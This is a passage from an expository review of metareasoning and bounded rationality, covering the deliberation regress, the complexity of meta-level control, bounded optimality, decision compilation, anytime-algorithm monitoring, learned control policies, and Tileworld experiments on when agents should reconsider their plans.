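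Adding one level for every whole number is not always enough. A procedure that uses a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end isn't in the list at any finite level, but it becomes an option once all those levels are available. Lipman therefore adds further levels on top of the whole infinite series, repeating this as often as necessary. He proves that a long enough series always reaches a fixed point. The proof assumes a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can use. Without that limit, each description of the agent's uncertainty would allow more computations than the description could cover, and no list would ever be complete.

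In Lipman's proof, the economist goes through these levels while building the model, and the agent doesn't have to. Once the model includes every option as the agent perceives it, Lipman argues, the agent must choose whichever one seems best. This rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but the choice may still be poor, because the agent's perceptions may be badly wrong. For example, the agent with the 500-digit number may be right to choose what looks best to it and still lose $100. The proof also doesn't give a designer a program to run.

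Mongin is less optimistic and argues that in some circumstances the regress makes it positively irrational to optimise. He uses a simple model of a firm's decision, adapted from work with Bernard Walliser in 1988. Lipman asks whether the list of options eventually stops growing, whereas work in Mongin's line concerns whether the recommended action eventually stops changing as one adds levels. The recommendation can keep changing even when the list is complete. For example, a firm might first conclude that it should calculate its output exactly, then that a rule of thumb is better once it takes comparing methods into account, and then that exact calculation is worthwhile after all if it compares them more quickly. According to Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), Mongin finds a solution only if the firm's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the state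 of the world, which would mean ignoring its evidence.

Thorstad rejects the assumption, shared by both projects, that the levels need a joint solution. On his view, an agent faces several separate decisions, including how to act and how to deliberate, and each has its own standard. He calls this *level separation*. For example, someone might book the first hotel that costs under $150, has three stars, offers breakfast and is within five miles of a conference. This may be the best way to decide, since comparing every hotel would take too long. But it may also lead them to reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and book a mediocre one near the top of their budget. Thorstad would say that they deliberated rationally but acted irrationally. Simon, by contrast, held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make the booking rational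 too.

The distinction also applies one level higher. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their quick method was bad for this problem, but their policy for deciding when to check quick answers may have been good, since checking all of them would take too much effort. A policy that avoids needless checking will sometimes let a mistake through, just as a well-set override lets Rosie miss some bargains.

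Level separation means that an agent can end the regress at one level without proving that stopping is best at every level above. Thorstad thinks people face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to reasons at higher ones. When a higher-level decision does arise, such as whether to engage in twelfth-order deliberation, the rational choice may be to do nothing. He contrasts this with Jon Elster's proposal to stop at some level and settle for a satisfactory option. Thorstad points out that satisficing requires a threshold and an order for examining the options, and that choosing these can require more deliberation.

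This is a convincing reply to the demand for justification, but it doesn't reduce the resources that deliberation uses. An agent that loses 0.3 per case by making estimates in the break-even example will do worse than the fixed rule, whatever standard applies at each level. Thorstad's separation is more useful to a designer for diagnosing errors. For example, a hotel-booking program can make one bad booking without needing to change, or make a good booking after spending its time badly.

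### How hard is it to choose the best computation?

Even an agent with a sound method may be unable to apply it in time. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that three common meta-level tasks are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most researchers believe that none exists.

One task is dividing time among several problems. Conitzer and Sandholm's example is a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default route for each fleet of trucks and a program that keeps improving the routes as it runs. The company knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours,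 it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city and none on the first two.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete even with perfect predictions. Their proof relies on programs that save nothing until they have finished preparatory work, so the company has to decide which ones are worth starting. That choice is equivalent to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. If every extra minute on a problem saved less than the one before, the company could quickly find the best way to divide its time. Conitzer and Sandholm note that returns tend to diminish, but usually not throughout a run, because many programs have a set-up phase or find new improvements when they switch methods.

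Another task is choosing which action to investigate. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2. Not digging is worth 1, and digging without finding anything is worth 0. The chance of finding gold is 1 in 8, and the chance is 1 in 2 for silver and for copper. The robot has five units of time for tests. Testing for silver takes three units, and testing for gold or copper takes two. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since finding copper would not change its plans. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Planning such sequences of tests is NP-hard, even if the agent can examine each action only once and every action is worth −1, 0 or 1.

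The remaining task is to choose tests that will reveal the agent's situation. Suppose a robot reaches a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a mistake would destroy the robot, so it walks away unless it is certain. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, which may prove that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen for it to land. If it hears a sound, it should then check whether it is indoors. If it hears nothing, it should check whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, while any plan that begins with a different test is worth at most 1/3. In general, choosing the best tests is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory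 that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Some of those problems are thought to be much harder than NP-complete ones.

These results concern optimal control in the worst case. With three cities and whole hours, there are only 21 ways to divide five hours, so the newspaper could check them all in far less time than it takes to plan a single delivery route. The difficulty grows with the number of problems and the number of questions the agent can ask. A good approximation may also be quick to find. Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not intend their results as an argument against metareasoning, and they suggest looking for special cases and approximate methods. The results do rule out a general-purpose meta-level that is both quick and always optimal, unless most researchers are wrong about these complexity classes. Even when the meta-level problem is in an easier class, solving it can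 add too much work to ignore. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes such a case, in which controlling a planner is in the same class as planning.

### Judging the whole program

Bounded optimality avoids asking for the best computation at each moment. Instead it asks which program would do best on the agent's machine. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define it as follows. Let *M* be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and **E** the set of environments in which the agent might find itself, each with a probability *p*(*E*). Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the utility of everything that happens in environment *E* when the machine runs program *l*. A bounded-optimal program is

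$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\,V(l, M, E)$$

The formula has no separate term for time spent thinking. A program that thinks too long acts too late, which lowers the utility of the outcome. The same is true of time spent making estimates or deciding whether to make them. Under bounded optimality, the best program may therefore use explicit control, implicit control, or both.

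A perfectly rational agent would have to produce the best action at every moment, and usually no program on its machine can do that. Good's type II rationality accounts for the resources deliberation uses, but Russell and Subramanian read it as requiring the best sequence of computations for each decision, and finding that sequence may itself take too much computation. But on any given machine, some program must do at least as well as all the others. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

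Russell and Subramanian find the best program for a much simpler agent, a machine that reads postcodes. It has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives, and it can run several reading methods in turn, acting on the best result so far. In one example, three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the machine should run only the 7-second method. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds, that method finishes in only 30% of cases, for an expected quality of 0.21. The 5-second method finishes half the time, for an expected quality of 0.25. Running the 2-second method before the 5-second one also gives 0.25, and no other program built from these methods does better.

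They also simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds. At the best rate of about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The advantage grew as the letters arrived less regularly. The running machine goes through its networks in a fixed order until a letter arrives, without estimating the value of anything, so here the bounded-optimal agent is under implicit control.

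Exact bounded optimality is a demanding goal because any small improvement to a program counts against its rivals. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version that ignores constant differences in speed, as computer scientists usually do when they compare algorithms. Let *n* measure the complexity of an environment, and let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the worst result that program *l* obtains in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if

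$$\exists k, n_0\ \forall l', n:\quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

where *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. In other words, for all sufficiently complex environments, a machine that is faster by some fixed factor would let the program match or beat any rival on the original machine. An agent that spends half its time on control can meet this standard if it spends the other half as well as possible, since doubling the machine's speed would make up for the overhead. The standard says little in practice if *k* is enormous.

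This looser standard also makes it possible to build a program without knowing the deadline. The program runs the best method for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. The first run that is long enough may take nearly twice as long as necessary, and the shorter runs before it together take nearly as long again. A machine four times faster makes up for both. In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting tests, this program on the faster machine did better for every arrival pattern tested than a program designed for that pattern on the original machine. It works when a signal marks the deadline, as the arrival of a letter does. If the answer instead loses value steadily with delay, the program can't determine when to stop unless someone gives it a target for the quality of its answer.

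### What remains for the designer

Tash objects that bounded optimality merely shifts the work to the designer. Finding the program that plays speed chess best on a given computer may be as hard as finding the ideal strategy for the game. The designer also has limited time and must decide how to use it. The agent can't take over this work by adding a meta-level, because someone has to choose what the meta-level may ignore. Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer who judges it from outside. Judging whether the designer worked rationally requires another outside view.

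Moving the work to the designer still helps, because the designer can do it once for many decisions and without the agent's deadline. In the earlier example, where half the cases need little computation and half need a lot, an estimate that takes 0.1 units of effort raises the average gain from 0.05 to 0.20. If designing the estimator takes the equivalent of 300 units, the added gain makes up for that effort after 2,000 cases. The same effort wouldn't be worthwhile for a single decision. The designer also doesn't have to find the best program, only one that improves on the old one by enough.

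But the savings depend on the designer's assumptions. In the mail sorter, someone has to supply the reading methods, their speed and accuracy, and the pattern of arrivals before an algorithm can work out the best sequence. Russell and Subramanian show that some of this information can be learned. If each learned method is within $\epsilon$ of the best method with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, for example, the loss is at most 0.04. This guarantee covers only the kinds of method that the designer allowed the sorter to learn and letters like those it was trained on, so it would no longer hold if the post office started sending parcels.

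## Can control be worked out in advance or learned?

Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter runs its networks in an order that an algorithm worked out in advance. Designers can also do other value calculations in advance. They can store finished decisions in a table, measure how quickly a program improves and use the measurements to plan its use, or train a policy on simulated problems. The agent then computes less while it runs, but it depends more on conditions staying as they were at design time.

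### From calculation to reflex

*Compilation* replaces reasoning at run time with a stored rule or policy that gives the same or nearly the same decisions faster. In *Do the Right Thing*, Russell and Wefald describe four *execution architectures*, which differ in the kind of knowledge an agent uses to reach a decision. A delivery robot with a low battery could use any of them.

| **Architecture** | **What the robot stores** | **What it does at run time** |
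|---|---|---|
| Decision-theoretic | The next delivery uses 10% of the charge, and running out is very bad | Predicts the outcome of each action and picks the best |
| Goal-based | The same facts about actions, plus the goal of reaching the charger | Looks for actions that achieve the goal |
| Action-utility | With a low battery, charging is worth 8 and delivering is worth 3 | Compares the stored values |
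| Condition-action | If the battery is low, charge | Checks the condition and acts |

The architectures range from the first, which is uncompiled, to the last, which is the most compiled and has rules that match the robot's sensor readings directly. Furcy explains that compilation can combine pieces of knowledge of the same kind or convert one kind into another. If the robot knows that a door leads to a corridor and the corridor leads to the charger, it can combine the two facts into a two-step route. If it works out that charging is best whenever the battery is low and stores only that conclusion, it has converted facts about outcomes into a condition-action rule.

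An exact rule may need so many conditions that it takes too much space to store and too much time to check. The designer can then use a rougher rule. "If the battery is low, charge" is wrong when the last delivery is next door to the charger, but it is quick to apply. The robot can use it as a default and let a more precise rule override it if there is time to check.

The same choices exist at the meta-level. A chess program could calculate what searching another move is worth, look up the usual value of searching in positions of that type, or stop when one move looks much better than the others. Russell and Wefald argue that a bounded-optimal agent should use all four architectures at both levels, so that it can learn as fast as possible in a complex domain where some parts are more regular than others.

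### When is a decision worth storing?

Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (1989), in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, compare a program that calculates each decision with one that looks it up. Take a program that decides whether to treat a patient for a disease, using *m* findings that are each present or absent. The findings are independent of one another once it is settled whether the patient has the disease. Each finding has a *weight*, $w_i$, the logarithm of how much more likely it is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The program should treat when

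$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i > \ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln O(H)$$

where $p^*$ is a treatment threshold like the one in the ventilator example, and $O(H)$ is the odds of disease before the program sees any findings.

For example, if 10% of patients have the disease and treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 20%, the weights must add up to more than 0.81 to justify treatment. Suppose there are three findings, which add 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2 when present and subtract the same amounts when absent. The total passes 0.81 only if the first two are both present, regardless of the third. A four-entry table of the first two findings therefore gives the same decisions as the full calculation. If the third finding had a weight of 0.5, a patient with the first and third but not the second would score 1.0, and using the table would wrongly leave that patient untreated.

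Adding the third finding to the table would correct this but double its size, since a table for *n* findings has $2^n$ entries. Heckerman and colleagues weigh such changes by the *net inferential value* of each design over its lifetime:

$$NIV = r\,(EV - PC) - MC$$

Here *EV* is the expected value of the program's decision in one case, *PC* is the average loss from the time the decision takes, *MC* is the cost of memory, and *r* converts the value of a single case into the value of all the cases the program will handle. A larger *r* makes a bigger table easier to justify, because the designer buys the memory once and benefits in every case.

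To choose the findings, the designer starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that raises this value most, stopping when no addition helps. The search can stop too soon if two findings are useful only together. A myopic agent may refuse the first of two useful computations for the same reason. Heckerman and colleagues suggest looking a few additions ahead. Once the table is finished, the designer compares it with the program that calculates.

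A table works best when a few findings carry most of the information. Heckerman and colleagues calculated that when some findings were strong, a table covering about 16 findings, with 65,536 one-bit entries, lost less than 1% of the value of full calculation. When most findings were weak, the same accuracy required about 50 findings and $2^{50}$ bits, or roughly 140 terabytes. These figures come from invented distributions of weights, not records of a real disease, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show which case medicine is closer to.

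*Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams* develops methods for automatically building decision trees that can save memory by checking only the findings that matter. In one of the paper's examples, the program acts at once if the first finding is present. Otherwise it checks a second, and it checks a third only if the second is present. The methods are partly for human teams that have to make life-and-death decisions quickly and can't run a full analysis on the spot.

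A stored decision also hides the assumptions behind it. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of patients with the disease from 10% to 30%. The threshold falls from 0.81 to −0.54, so a patient with only the first finding should now receive treatment. The calculating program needs one new number to get this right, whereas someone has to notice that the table is out of date and rebuild it.

### Scheduling thought from measured performance

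A designer can measure how useful the agent's reasoning methods are instead of storing decisions about the task. This is easiest with an *anytime algorithm*, which always has an answer ready and keeps improving it, as Cox and Raja's anytime planner does. Schut and Wooldridge add that the agent must be able to pause and resume the algorithm with negligible overhead.

A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each amount of running time. Designers usually obtain it by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who introduced the term, used these profiles in *deliberation scheduling*, a method that divides an agent's thinking time among several future events. They tried it on a simulated robot courier that had to choose the order of its deliveries and the path between them.

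Suppose a robot has to answer request 1 within 6 seconds and request 2 within 10, and uses a separate anytime algorithm for each. The answer to request 1 improves by 5 points a second for the first 2 seconds of work, by 3 points a second for the next 2, and by 1 point a second after that. The answer to request 2 improves by 4 points a second for the first 5 seconds and by 2 points a second after that.

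Boddy and Dean's method works backwards from the last event. The final 4 seconds must go to request 2, because by then it is too late to improve the answer to request 1. The method then divides the first 6 seconds, giving each portion to whichever request would gain more from it. Request 1 gets 2 seconds at 5 points per second. Request 2, which already has 4 seconds, gets 1 more at its fast rate of 4 points. Request 1 gets another 2 seconds at 3 points each, and request 2 gets the remaining second at 2 points. The robot then puts the portions in order, working on request 1 for 4 seconds and then on request 2 for 6.

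| **Method** | **Request 1** | **Request 2** | **Total** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on whichever request is due first | 6 s, 18 points | 4 s, 16 points | 34 |
| Work on whichever answer is improving faster | 2 s, 10 points | 8 s, 26 points | 36 |
| Work backwards from the last event | 4 s, 16 points | 6 s, 22 points | 38 |

The second method does worse than the third because it spends early seconds on request 2, although only request 1 needed time that early. Boddy and Dean proved that working backwards gives the best possible schedule if the robot knows when the events will happen, the value of one answer doesn't depend on the other, and every algorithm has diminishing returns. They also extended the method to events whose timing is uncertain.

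The method requires diminishing returns. If the algorithm for request 1 needed a second of preparation before it improved anything, its first gain would be zero, and the method would give all the time to request 2. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that scheduling algorithms with such set-up phases is NP-complete.

The robot calculates this schedule as it runs, so the control is still explicit, but it relies on curves measured earlier. A particular request may not follow its curve. If request 1 is unusually difficult and its answer keeps improving by 5 points a second, the schedule earns 42 points, while spending all of the first 6 seconds on request 1 would have earned 46. A robot that follows the schedule without checking its progress cannot correct the mistake.

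### Deciding when to check

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, let the agent check its progress and stop early or continue accordingly. Their profile gives the probability $\Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)$ that an answer of quality $q_i$ will have quality $q_j$ after a further time $\Delta t$. If $U(q,t)$ is the utility of acting at time *t* on an answer of quality *q*, the value of being at that point in the run is

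$$V(q_i,t)=\max\Big\{U(q_i,t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j\mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,t+\Delta t)\Big\}$$

The first option is to stop and the second is to run for one more step. A computer can solve this equation in advance, working backwards from the longest permitted run, and store the better option for every combination of quality and time. The running agent then looks up whether to stop, so control is now implicit. Horvitz calls this approach the compilation of metareasoning. Because the stored choices account for every later decision, the agent avoids myopic errors without estimating anything at run time.

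The equation assumes that checking is free. Often it isn't, because the agent has to interrupt its work or do a separate calculation to judge the answer. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore have the policy choose both how long to run next and whether to check at the end. If each check costs *C*, the value becomes

$$V_c(q_i,t)=\max_{\Delta t}\,\max\Big\{\sum_j \Pr(q_j\mid q_i,\Delta t)\,U(q_j,t+\Delta t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j\mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V_c(q_j,t+\Delta t)-C\Big\}$$

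where the first option is to run for $\Delta t$ and act without looking, and the second is to run for $\Delta t$, check and decide again.

Consider a planner that can run for at most two minutes. Each minute it runs lowers the final payoff by 2. After one minute, its plan is equally likely to be good (worth 10) or poor (worth 4). A second minute turns a poor plan into a good one half the time and leaves a good plan unchanged.

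| **Strategy** | **Average payoff** |
|---|---|
| Run for one minute, then act | 5 |
| Run for two minutes, then act | 4.5 |
| Run for one minute, check, and continue only if the plan is poor | 5.5 − *C* |

Checking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.5. Above that, the agent does better by running for exactly one minute and acting on whatever it has. The method can also find policies in between, such as checking rarely at first and more often later.

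It isn't always clear what the agent should check. Hansen and Zilberstein describe two route-planning problems whose shortest tours have lengths of 100 and 250. A tour of length 260 is terrible for the first problem but nearly perfect for the second, so length alone is a poor guide to how much a tour will improve. The ratio to the shortest tour would be better, but the agent would have to know the shortest tour to calculate it. Some programs use upper and lower bounds on the error, as Horvitz did in his medical work. More recent controllers for planners that face uncertain outcomes learn to predict the value of the current plan from the time spent, the planner's internal settings and the difficulty of the problem.

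### Building the profile during the run

*Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) argues against measuring profiles in advance. Designers often have to solve more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks and may be impossible for the hardest problems. They have to repeat this whenever the algorithm or the machine changes. They also have to guess which problems the agent will meet, and even if they guess correctly, an average over many problems may describe the present one badly.

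Their alternative is to record the answer's quality at regular intervals during the run, fit a curve to the record and extend it forward. The agent stops when no point on the projected curve has a higher utility than acting now. It repeats the projection at every check, so the forecast usually improves as the run goes on.

They compared this method with Hansen and Zilberstein's on route-planning problems with 50 to 90 cities, checking about ten times a second. The average loss of utility with the projected curve was 1.1% to 1.6%, depending on the number of cities, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% with the policy computed in advance. The projected curve also gave better results on two job-scheduling problems.

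Looking ahead mattered more than the source of the forecast. A myopic agent, which considers only the next step, lost 14% to 37% with the projected curve and 34% to 57% with the measured profile. These algorithms sometimes improve little for a while, and a myopic agent stops when that happens.

The projected curve adapts to the current problem, but it brings back some explicit control, because the agent estimates the value of continuing at every check. Svegliato and colleagues also have to choose the curve's general shape, and they use shapes that flatten out over time because most anytime algorithms improve more slowly the longer they run. An algorithm that stalled for a long time and then suddenly improved would not fit such a curve, and the agent would probably stop during the stall.

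### Learning a policy from experience

Deciding when to stop a single algorithm is fairly simple. Raja and Lesser (2007), in *A Framework for Meta-level Control in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that must also decide when to schedule their tasks or coordinate with other agents, and how much effort to spend doing so. Raja (2003), in *Meta-Level Control in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a policy for such decisions by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns which lead to the most reward.

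In the simulation, tasks with deadlines arrive at unpredictable times over a run of 500 time units. The agent can accept, delay or reject each one. It can use a simple scheduler that takes 2 units or a detailed one that takes 4 to 18, and it can reschedule if a task goes badly. Only completed tasks earn utility, so time spent scheduling is useful only if it leads to better task choices. In the busiest environment, a program that always ran the detailed scheduler spent 56% of its time on control.

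Raja reduced the description of the agent's situation to a few coarse features, such as whether a new task has high, medium or low utility, because a full description would be far too large to learn from. The agent first made random decisions in 3,000 training runs, which took about 150 hours. From the results, Raja estimated how likely each decision was to lead from one situation to another and the reward it produced, then calculated the best policy for this estimated model. The trained agent only has to work out the features and look up its decision.

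Raja compared the policy with two sets of hand-written rules, the better of which also used predictions about future tasks:

| **Environment** | **Utility: learned policy** | **Utility: better rules** | **Time on control: learned policy** | **Time on control: better rules** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium arrival rate, medium deadlines | 208 | 205 | 18% | 20% |
| Medium arrival rate, tight deadlines | 156 | 117 | 18% | 25% |
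| High arrival rate, tight deadlines | 161 | 125 | 27% | 35% |
| Low arrival rate, medium deadlines | 140 | 135 | 7% | 10% |

The learned policy had its largest advantage over the rules when deadlines were tight, earning about 30% more. Learning to consider long-term effects made a significant difference only with medium deadlines. With tight deadlines, a policy trained to look one step ahead did about as well, perhaps because the situation changed too quickly for longer forecasts to be useful.

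Raja trained a separate policy for each environment and tested it in the same one. The results therefore show that an agent can learn good control for known conditions, but they don't show how it would cope if a quiet period became a busy one. More training didn't always help. In the busiest environment, the policy earned 154 after 1,000 training runs, 139 after 2,000 and 161 after 3,000.

Learning control is harder when several agents are learning, because each one's decisions change the conditions the others face. In a preliminary test with two agents, Raja fixed one agent's policy while the other learned, and the two agents did slightly better than with the hand-written rules. *Towards Multiagent Meta-Level Control* proposes that agents learn their policies offline and then use what they have learned about rewards in a joint optimisation to prevent conflicting decisions.

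### Learning the value of a computation

*Learning to select computations* takes a different approach and learns a formula for the value of computation, which the agent then applies at run time. The benefit of computing usually lies between two quantities that are easier to find than the true value. The lower one is the myopic value of information, $VOI_1$, which leaves out the cost of the computation. The upper one is the value of perfect information, *VPI*, which is the gain from learning everything relevant to the decision. The method estimates the value of computation *c* as

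$$\widehat{VOC}(c) = w_1\,VOI_1(c) + w_2\,VPI + w_3\,VPI_{sub}(c) - w_4\,\text{cost}(c)$$

where $VPI_{sub}$ is the value of perfect information about only the matters that *c* concerns. The first three weights add up to 1. The program tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that earn the most.

This formula can correct the myopic error in the earlier example, where an alternative valued at 8 moves up or down by 1.5 with each step, the default is worth 10, and each of at most two steps costs 0.1. The first step has a myopic value of 0, and perfect information, here the results of both steps, is worth 0.25. If the agent weights these two values equally and subtracts the cost of one step, it values the first step at 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025 and takes it. If the estimate then rises to 9.5, the myopic value and the value of perfect information are both 0.5, so the agent continues.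 If the estimate falls to 6.5, both are 0 and the agent stops. These decisions match the optimal policy.

In tests with two to five options of unknown quality, the learned formula reached 99.1% of the best possible performance. It did far better than myopic control and almost as well as Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy. A general-purpose neural network did worse than all three despite training on many more simulated problems, which suggests that much of the formula's success came from its ready-made quantities. On small planning problems, the formula reached 98.4% of the optimum. On larger ones, where finding the optimum would have taken more than six hours, it did better than the myopic and blinkered methods.

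These tests left out the time the agent needs to apply the formula, but a further simulated test included it. In that test, an emergency manager has 24 hours before a tornado arrives and one supercomputer that can simulate the damage to one city at a time. Evacuating a city carries a penalty of 1 and failing to evacuate a badly hit city carries a penalty of 20, so evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of serious damage is above 5%. Each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next city with the formula took about 3 milliseconds for 30 cities, and even with a generous allowance for this time, the manager lost at most one simulation. The manager made better decisions with the formula than by dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, especially when there were 30 cities.

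The manager's weights, which the program learned for 20 cities and 50 simulations, also worked for 10 and 30 cities. A formula can transfer like this because the agent recalculates the values of information for each new problem and only the weights stay fixed. But the calculation assumes that the agent has an exact model of what its computations may reveal. If the weather simulations were biased, the manager would misjudge which cities to simulate and trust the results too much. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities.

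Budd and colleagues' robot controller lies between Raja's policy and this formula, because it compares planning with acting at each step but doesn't calculate the value of information.

### How many ways of reasoning are worth having?

Russell and Wefald's agent has four architectures to choose from at each level, and choosing takes effort. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths asked how many reasoning systems an agent should have if it must also choose among them. They studied single choices between two options and planning under uncertainty. The agent did better with more systems when its problems varied a lot, and with fewer when choosing among them took a lot of effort. Where two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate, as in dual-process theories of human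 thinking.

An example shows why the best number of methods is often small. Suppose an agent's problems are equally likely to need 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds of reasoning. Each of its methods runs for a fixed time, and the agent always picks the shortest one that is long enough. The agent takes longer to choose when it has more methods.

| **Methods** | **Average reasoning time** | **Total if each extra method adds 0.1 s** | **Total if each adds 0.5 s** | **Total if each adds 1.5 s** |
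|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s only | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| 2 s and 8 s | 5 s | 5.1 s | 5.5 s | 6.5 s |
| 2 s, 4 s and 8 s | 4 s | 4.2 s | 5 s | 7 s |
| 1 s, 2 s, 4 s and 8 s | 3.75 s | 4.05 s | 5.25 s | 8.25 s |

The second method saves 3 seconds on average, the third saves 1 and the fourth saves only a quarter of a second. An agent that can choose quickly should have all four, but if each extra method adds 1.5 seconds to the choice, two are best. If the problems later become uniformly hard, the agent with two methods will take 9.5 seconds on each, because it still spends 1.5 seconds choosing and then always picks the slow method.

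## What did experiments with planning and search agents find?

A control method that seems sound in theory may still fail if the world changes faster than the designer expected or if the control itself takes too long. From 1990 onwards, researchers tested this in small simulated worlds where they could set the speed of change and the length of planning. Others used board games and puzzles, which don't change while the program searches, but the program must still choose which positions to examine and when to move.

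### Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a grid of tiles and holes in which holes appear and disappear while a robot works. The experimenter can adjust both the world and the robot, and so can test one robot in calm and hectic worlds or several robots in the same world.

Pollack and Ringuette used Tileworld to test the architecture designed for Rosie. A single threshold, measured in points, set the robot's boldness. They expected the best strategy to depend on the robot's surroundings, and considered it an open question whether designers of agents for complex domains could avoid run-time reasoning altogether by compiling every decision beforehand.

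In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared their cautious, intermediate and bold agents in Tileworld. Which agent did best depended on how fast the world changed.

Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge compared the two extremes again in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, as a benchmark for a new kind of agent. They simplified the game by removing the tiles. The agent scores by reaching a hole, can move in eight directions and sees the whole 20-by-20 grid. Every hole is worth the same, so the agent heads for the nearest one.

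Schut and Wooldridge varied dynamism and planning time. *Dynamism*, which ranged from 1 to 80, is the speed of the world relative to the agent. Holes last between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, so at a dynamism of 80 a hole exists for only 3 to 12 of the agent's steps. Planning took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps per plan. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps and measured *effectiveness*, the agent's score as a share of the score it could in principle have achieved.

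When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds. As the rate of change rose, the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28, where a hole lasts roughly 9 to 34 steps. Schut and Wooldridge explain that an agent should stick to a plan while little is likely to change and drop it quickly when a lot is likely to change.

The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is still odd, because deliberation that takes no time should never harm an agent that chooses well. This may be because the nearest hole isn't always the best target. An agent that turns back for a slightly nearer hole may lose the one it was approaching, and a cautious agent has more chances to make this mistake.

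Slow planning hurt the cautious agent most. It replans after every move, so when a plan takes 4 time steps to make, it can move only once every 5 time steps. If a hole is 10 moves away, a bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 time steps, while the cautious agent takes 50.

### Choosing commitment at run time

Schut and Wooldridge's experiment included a new adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. Like other intention-based agents, it runs in a loop. It observes the world, updates its beliefs and calls a function that determines whether to deliberate. If so, it chooses an intention and makes a new plan. Either way, it then carries out the next step of its current plan.

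In earlier agents of this type, the designer fixed the policy for reconsidering intentions. Schut and Wooldridge replaced it with Russell and Wefald's comparison between acting and computing. The default action is the next step of the current plan, and the only available computation is deliberation about which intention to pursue. With no other computations to rank, the agent only has to estimate whether deliberating is worth more than acting, assuming it will act as soon as it has deliberated.

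In Tileworld, the adaptive agent uses the rule Cariani criticised, which compares the distance to the intended hole with the average distance divided by the number of new holes. The agent is not told when or where holes appear, so it estimates their number from what it knows about the rate of change.

If the average distance is 10, an agent 8 steps from its hole will reconsider once it expects more than 1.25 new holes, while an agent 2 steps away will wait until it expects more than 5. The agent becomes more committed as it gets closer to its goal, which neither fixed policy allows.

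When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both fixed agents at every rate of change. Its lead over the bold agent shrank as planning took longer, and when a plan took 4 steps the two were about equally effective. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent still did better overall because it made far fewer moves. That is fair if moving uses up something besides time, such as battery power, since the effectiveness score already reflects time.

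The adaptive agent was less committed to its plans when the world changed faster and when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge argue that more can happen during a long planning period, so the agent has more reason to replan soon afterwards. But replanning also uses more time when planning is slow. The general model subtracts the time spent deliberating, while the Tileworld rule ignores it and compares only distances and an estimated number of holes. An agent that took planning time into account might have kept more of its lead.

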